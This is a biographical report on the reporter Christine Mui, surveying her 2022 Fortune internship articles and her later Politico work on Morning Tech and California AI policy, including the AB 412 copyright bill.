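# Christine Mui: early work at Fortune and technology reporting at Politico

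## Who Christine Mui is, and the summer at Fortune

Christine Mui is a journalist who reports on technology for Politico, the American political news organization. In the summer of 2022, Mui was an editorial intern at Fortune, the business magazine, and wrote for its website about inflation, airlines, abortion, TikTok and many other subjects. Mui has since contributed to Politico's Morning Tech newsletter and reported on California AI policy.

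The public record of a working reporter consists mostly of credits on published work, and some credits are better evidence of what the reporter wrote than others. A byline names the writer of an article and ties them to the whole text, though not necessarily to the headline, which an editor often writes. A contributor credit, the "With help from" line in a newsletter, is weaker evidence. It names reporters who supplied items but did not write the issue, and readers usually cannot tell who supplied which items. A beat is the subject or place that editors assign a reporter to cover. Newsrooms do not always announce beats, so outsiders tend to infer them from a series of bylines. This is reasonable, but it can mislead when the series is short.

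Mui has many bylines from the Fortune internship. The magazine's author page, *Christine Mui*, has an archive of articles and a one-sentence biography that mentions the summer internship. It lists no university, student newspaper or previous employer, and Mui's education and earlier jobs have not been established. This report does not use Politico's staff page for Mui.

### Seventy-two articles in eleven weeks

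The archive contains 72 articles. Fortune published the earliest two on June 1, 2022. One covered a warning by JPMorgan Chase head Jamie Dimon of a coming economic "hurricane", and the other covered President Biden's remarks on the anniversary of the 1921 massacre in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The last article, published on August 14, was about people who had accepted money to move to Tulsa.

In between, Mui averaged nearly one article a day, weekends included: 30 in June, 30 in July and 12 in the first half of August. Two of the 72 articles have shared bylines. Fortune credits Alex Scimecca and Mui with a report from outside the Supreme Court on the day it overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right. It also lists Mui, after Colin Lodewick, as one of several authors on a guide to abortion law in every state. People outside the newsroom can't tell how much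 of either piece Mui wrote.

Fortune's own section labels divide the articles as follows.

| Fortune section | Articles | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 16 | Office buildings losing value to remote work |
| Lifestyle | 13 | Delta's $10,000 offers to passengers on an oversold flight |
| Health | 11 | The tampon shortage |
| Tech | 8 | Amazon's new warehouse robots |
| Personal Finance | 7 | Colorado's end to sales tax on diapers |
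| Politics | 7 | Florida's inflation relief checks |
| Retail | 5 | Mass resignations at two GameStop stores |
| Five other sections, one article each | 5 | Tiffany's necklaces for owners of CryptoPunk tokens |

Fortune's section labels are only a rough guide to what the articles cover. It filed the first color pictures from the James Webb space telescope under Politics and chaos at Heathrow airport under Lifestyle. Going by the headlines, ten articles concern abortion or reproductive rights, nearly all of them published after the Supreme Court's ruling, and Fortune spread those ten over five sections. Eight are about inflation or the prospect of a recession, six about airlines and airports, and five about the business of selling cars and vans. This looks like general assignment work rather than a beat, with an intern covering whatever news came up that day, and it would be a mistake to see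 an early specialism in technology there.

### Announcements, data and interviews

At this pace, Mui had to base much of her work on material others had already released. On July 12, Walmart agreed to buy 4,500 electric delivery vans from Canoo, a little-known Arkansas company, with an option to buy up to 10,000. Mui's *Walmart just ordered 4,500 electric cars from an EV company* (2022) appeared the same afternoon. Neither company would disclose the price, but Mui noted that the delivery model sold for $34,750, which would put the order at about $156 million at list price. Canoo's shares jumped roughly 70% on the news.

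The background is the best part of that story. Two months earlier, Canoo had warned of "substantial doubt" about whether it had the money to stay in business, and none of its vehicles was available yet. A Walmart spokesperson told Fortune that the retailer was concentrating on the 4,500 for now and also had agreements for electric vans with Ford and BrightDrop, a General Motors brand. The other two people in the article, David Guggina of Walmart and Canoo's chief executive, Tony Aquila, spoke only through prepared statements.

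*The rent is too d\*mn high for Gen Z* (August 9, 2022) drew mainly on a Bank of America research note that compared its customers' median rent payments in July with those of a year before. Payments rose 7.4% overall, with increases of 16% for people born after 1996, 11% for younger millennials, 7% for older millennials, 5% for Generation X and 3% for baby boomers. Mui attributed the jump to the end of pandemic discounts, which landlords had offered to keep tenants in the cities and began to withdraw in 2021. She also cited two surveys, including one by the personal finance company Credit Karma in which about 29% of Generation Z described living at home as a long-term housing solution.

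The article quotes the bank's report but no renters, landlords or economists. That matters a little, because the median payment can rise even when the rent of a given apartment doesn't. Mui does not mention that people in their early twenties also move out of shared apartments into places of their own, which alone would raise their median payment.

Mui's *After putting a dent in Facebook and Instagram* (2022), published on July 28, has the thinnest evidence of the five stories here. The news site Insider had already reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, applied in May to register "TikTok Music" as a US trademark. The application covered an app in which users could buy, play and share songs, make playlists and comment on the music. Spotify and Apple Music did not then offer comments. Mui also discussed Resso, a streaming app that ByteDance already ran in Brazil, India and Indonesia.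 To show TikTok's influence, she cited the company's own figures, according to which more than 175 songs that trended on the app in 2021 went on to chart on the Billboard Hot 100.

All of this made a streaming service plausible. Fortune went further in its headline, presenting Spotify as TikTok's "next" target. But the trademark office had not yet assigned an attorney to the application, and companies sometimes register names they never use. TikTok and ByteDance did not answer Fortune's questions, and Mui quoted nobody from the music business.

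Five hours after the TikTok story, Fortune published Mui's *The teen who started a Twitter account tracking Elon Musk's jet* (2022), which draws on an interview with Jack Sweeney, a 19-year-old student at the University of Central Florida. Sweeney had turned down $5,000 from Musk to stop posting the plane's movements, and by then he ran 30 flight-tracking accounts. One, which followed celebrities, had just recorded a 17-minute flight within California by a jet belonging to the television personality Kylie Jenner, and Twitter users called her a "climate criminal".

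Sweeney agreed with the label but told Mui that Jenner was probably not on board and that the crew was most likely moving the empty plane to a parking spot. Mui checked this explanation against a local report on jets avoiding the fees at large airports, and against a comment by the rapper Drake, who had given the same explanation for a 14-minute flight of his own. Drake did not respond to Fortune, and a spokesperson for Jenner and Kim Kardashian declined to comment on the record.

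Mui also wrote that climate advocacy was never Sweeney's main reason for starting the celebrity account, which began to show fuel and carbon estimates only that spring, because followers had asked for them. Sweeney was annoyed by the hypocrisy of stars who "say one thing and then do another". A year later, Fortune (2023) used that remark again in a story about the Musk tracker, and wrote that Sweeney had tracked celebrities partly to expose people who claim to care about the climate. Sweeney's motives seem more casual in Mui's original interview, where he was "in it for all kinds of reasons", thought private jets should stay legal, and hoped that companies selling carbon offsets might get in touch.

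Mui's last article of the internship, *Cheaper rent, more room, and a chance to 'establish roots'* (2022), is the most fully reported of the five. It covers Tulsa Remote, a program that pays remote workers $10,000 to move to Tulsa and had brought in more than 1,800 people since 2019. About 70 American cities and towns offered similar incentives, some worth up to $20,000. Mui wanted to know why Tulsa had drawn the most people when its payment did not rank in the top ten.

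The answer from four named people was housing and community. J.T. Kelley, a 29-year-old in tech sales, was about to leave a $1,600 one-bedroom apartment in Austin for a cheaper three-bedroom rental with a yard. West Virginia's $20,000 offer had not tempted Kelley, who joked that it would take $50,000 and a beautiful house. Evelyn Gallagher, who ran a one-person marketing agency in Denver, had been lonely and wanted a ready-made network. Evan Hock, a cofounder of MakeMyMove, an online marketplace for such offers, said they appealed most to people in early or mid-career who could not afford to buy a home where they lived. Justin Harlan, the program's managing director, said people stayed because of the community.

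The reporting is weaker on that last claim. Tulsa Remote reported a 90% retention rate after the first year, when the payments stop. Kelley had not yet moved and Gallagher had arrived that week, so neither could say what a year in Tulsa was like, and the program was the only source for the figure.

### Technology, AI and regulation

Eight of the 72 articles ran under Fortune's Tech label. Four of these are about TikTok or people with a following on it, including a man who had posed as a federal agent and a crowd of teenagers who wore suits to a *Minions* film. Including articles on electric vehicles, the Tiffany tokens, Sweeney's bots and a fight over Wikipedia's page on recessions would add six more and bring the share to about a fifth.

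Only one article is mainly about AI and the limits on its use. On June 21, Fortune (2022) published Mui's report that Microsoft would stop selling software that guesses a person's emotions, gender or age from their face. New customers immediately lost access to emotion detection and had to apply for approval to use the company's other facial recognition services. Existing customers had a year to obtain approval. Microsoft kept the technology in Seeing AI, an app that describes objects to people with impaired vision.

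Mui explained Microsoft's decision with quotations from company blog posts. Sarah Bird, a product manager in Microsoft's cloud AI unit, wrote that experts did not agree on a definition of "emotions" and that the link between facial expressions and feelings did not hold across regions and demographics. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, tied the decision to a new 27-page internal standard. Mui also mentioned, without naming them, academics who had criticized such tools for years and had found that even the best facial recognition systems misidentify women and people with darker skin more often.

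Mui's article is a competent account of a company's decision, with the law as background. In the one paragraph on public regulation, Mui reported that American and European legislators were debating facial recognition, that New York City would tighten its rules on automated screening of job applicants in 2023, and that Microsoft had pledged in 2020 not to sell facial recognition technology to police until a federal law existed. Mui quoted no legislator or regulator.

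Two other Tech stories are about machines that steer themselves. Mui's *Sam's Clubs in the Dallas area are getting toilet paper deliveries* (June 7, 2022) described the start-up Gatik's plan to use driverless trucks to supply 34 warehouse stores. It relied on a company blog post, a supplier's statement and the chief executive's interview with TechCrunch, and did not cover safety or licensing. Fortune corrected the headline the next day because it had named the wrong company.

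Mui's *The Amazon robots are here* (June 22, 2022) is the more skeptical of the two. Amazon had presented Proteus, a robot that moves carts around a warehouse and stops when a person steps into its path, as a way to prevent injuries to workers. Mui countered with a 2020 investigation by Reveal and the Center for Investigative Reporting, which found that serious injuries were more than 50% more common at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without, because the robots' speed pushed people to work faster. Mui also cited a leaked memo in which Amazon expected to run out of people to hire for its US warehouses by 2024, which gave the company a motive to automate that had little to do with safety.

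Mui's *YouTube says it will crack down on abortion misinformation* (2022) came closest to being a second story about technology policy, though it concerned a company's rules for its own platform. YouTube said on July 22 that it would remove videos that gave instructions for unsafe abortions or made false claims about the procedure's safety. Ivy Choi, a spokesperson, gave the example of the claim that abortion usually leads to infertility or cancer. Mui pointed out that YouTube had said nothing for almost a month after the Supreme Court's ruling, although its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, had raised the risk of misinformation in May. Mui also reported that a search of the site that Friday afternoon turned up mostly news reports warning against herbal abortions and videos about the same herbs for unrelated uses, and wrote that it was unclear how common the dangerous videos had been on YouTube.

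## Politico: Morning Tech and California AI policy

Mui's earliest confirmed work for Politico is a contributor credit in the November 20, 2025, issue of Morning Tech, Politico's technology policy newsletter. That was more than three years after the Fortune internship ended. Mui could have joined Politico well before that issue, but the start date is unconfirmed.

### Morning Tech and its writers

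Politico sends out Morning Tech before the working day in Washington begins. The February 6 issue, *House Science subcommittees dive into AI, science innovation* (2024), went out at 5:45 a.m. and led with that day's business in the House of Representatives. The next morning's issue, *The race to regulate deepfakes, AI before November* (2024), covered state legislatures' attempts to act on deepfakes before the elections.

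A lead writer puts each issue together and addresses readers in the first person. The February 6 writer, for example, mentioned watching *The Bachelor* with a roommate. The contributors can change completely from one day to the next. John Hendel, Alfred Ng and Mohar Chatterjee contributed to the February 6 issue, and Brendan Bordelon and Rebecca Kern to the February 7 issue. A single credit therefore doesn't prove that a reporter contributed regularly.

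The lead writer also changes, though less often. Politico's undated staff biography, *Cristiano Lima*, describes Lima as a former Morning Tech author. *Culhane becomes Politico's Morning Tech writer* (Roush, 2023), a notice on the trade site Talking Biz News, reports that Mallory Culhane became the main writer in February 2023. On October 24, 2025, the same site's *Politico taps Long for tech team and Morning Tech newsletter* (Roush, 2025) announced that Katherine Long, an assistant editor at Politico, would anchor the newsletter from the following week.

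Less than a month later, Gabby Miller wrote the November 20 issue, *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025), with help from Ng, Cheyenne Haslett, Benjamin Guggenheim, Bordelon and Mui. Miller may have been filling in for Long, or the two may have shared the job.

Mui was thus a contributor to Morning Tech on that date, and is not the confirmed author of any issue. Contributors sometimes go on to lead the newsletter, as Culhane did according to Roush, but there is no sign that Mui did.

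### Silicon Valley reporter

Politico called Mui its "Silicon Valley reporter" in a December 10, 2025, newsletter and used the same title six months later for a briefing to subscribers of Politico Pro, its service for policy professionals.

Politico held the briefing, *AI and Tech State of Play*, on June 11, 2026, and advertised it as an interactive session on the politics and regulation of technology. The program covered the Trump administration's national security approach to AI, policy on social media, children's privacy and chips, and the role of AI and data centers in the midterm elections. Politico did not say which speaker would cover which subject.

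Mui was one of five speakers. Miller, Haslett and Bordelon had worked on the same Morning Tech issue in November. Miller was now listed as Capitol Hill tech reporter, Haslett covered the White House, and Bordelon covered the influence of AI and technology interests. The fifth speaker was John Hewitt Jones, the deputy technology editor. Only Mui had a title that indicated a post outside Washington.

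Mui's title, "Silicon Valley reporter," suggests a focus on the Valley's companies and people, whose interests often involve the state legislature. Politico gave the California AI policy beat to someone else. In February 2025 it hired Chase DiFeliciantonio from the *San Francisco Chronicle* to cover AI and automation policy in the state (Roush, 2025, *Politico hires DiFeliciantonio to cover AI policy in California*). Two weeks later, Roush (2025), in *Politico names Anderson its California tech editor*, reported that Emma Anderson would direct coverage of state policy on social media, AI and privacy. Another colleague, Tyler Katzenberger, was the technology reporter in Sacramento, the state capital.

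No similar trade-press notice of Mui's own hiring or change of beat has been found, so it is unclear whether Mui started at Politico in Silicon Valley or moved there from another post at Politico.

### Hollywood, copyright and AB 412

Mui's one confirmed byline on California AI policy is in that December newsletter, an issue of Technology: California Decoded, which Politico sells as part of its Pro service. She shares the byline on the issue, *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over* (Katzenberger, Mui and Ventura, 2025), with two other reporters, and Anderson is credited as a contributor. Within the issue, only a short item on a Medicaid lawsuit is credited to an individual reporter, Katzenberger.

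The main story, which Politico labeled analysis, covers a legislative hearing at Stanford University on December 8, 2025. Actors, animators and other creative workers came to support AB 412, a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the State Assembly's privacy committee. The bill would require AI developers to display certain training data online and let copyright holders ask which of their works a developer had used to train a model. It had stalled in the Senate Judiciary Committee earlier that year.

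Supporters spoke mostly about their livelihoods. Danny Lin, president of the Animation Guild, said that Los Angeles was "bleeding out" and that AI was worsening a problem it had not created. Jason George, an actor on the national board of the union SAG-AFTRA, told the newsletter that all voice artists would probably be in trouble within three to five years. He also expected films to become mediocre as AI took over the more routine creative work, such as storyboards. These forecasts come from people with jobs at stake, and Katzenberger and colleagues gave no employment figures alongside them.

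Technology companies and industry groups had argued that the bill was technically infeasible and would force firms to reveal trade secrets. The reporters agreed that identifying copyrighted work in training data is "challenging", but cited no independent engineer on how hard it would be. The only company to testify was OpenAI, whose copyright policy counsel, Mark Gray, stressed collaboration between media and technology companies and acknowledged that some uses of AI raise concern. Bauer-Kahan said that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had not answered their invitations, and none of the four responded to Politico either.

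Pamela Samuelson, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, raised the most serious objection, telling the hearing that federal copyright law limits what states may do in this area. She had consulted half a dozen colleagues in the field, who thought a court would probably strike down AB 412. If they are right, better technology for tracing training data would not save the bill.

Bauer-Kahan disagreed, telling the reporters that companies would sue over any bill and that the state was on strong legal ground. She planned to rework AB 412 for the 2026 session using information from the hearing. Tom Umberg, whose Judiciary Committee held the bill, said the issue was too important to leave without "some solution" but stopped short of endorsing AB 412.

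### Lurie and the fight over state AI laws

The same issue of California Decoded has a shorter item on Daniel Lurie, the mayor of San Francisco. At Fortune's AI conference in the city on December 9, Lurie said that rules specific to one city, or "maybe even state specific", drive people elsewhere. He wanted a broader federal approach.

The remark was notable for its timing. Investors and industry lobbyists were pressing for a federal measure to override state AI laws, and had just failed to get one into the annual defense bill. President Trump had then announced that he would sign an executive order that week against state involvement in AI rules. The Democratic mayor of the leading AI companies' home city seemed to be giving the campaign some support.

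Katzenberger and colleagues cautioned that Lurie had not fully entered the debate and was not arguing for deregulation at either level. Lurie had also said that AI needs "regulations and guardrails", spoken approvingly of the work in Sacramento, and admitted to not having weighed in on AI policy before. But the reporters pointed out that the mayor's economic agenda depended on the city's office market and conference trade, which AI companies had helped to revive.

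California's main AI safety law at the time was SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law before it passed, removing safety and liability provisions.

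Politico also covered SB 53, but no confirmed byline connects Mui to that coverage. There is no confirmed story by Mui on the California AI disputes of 2026 either.
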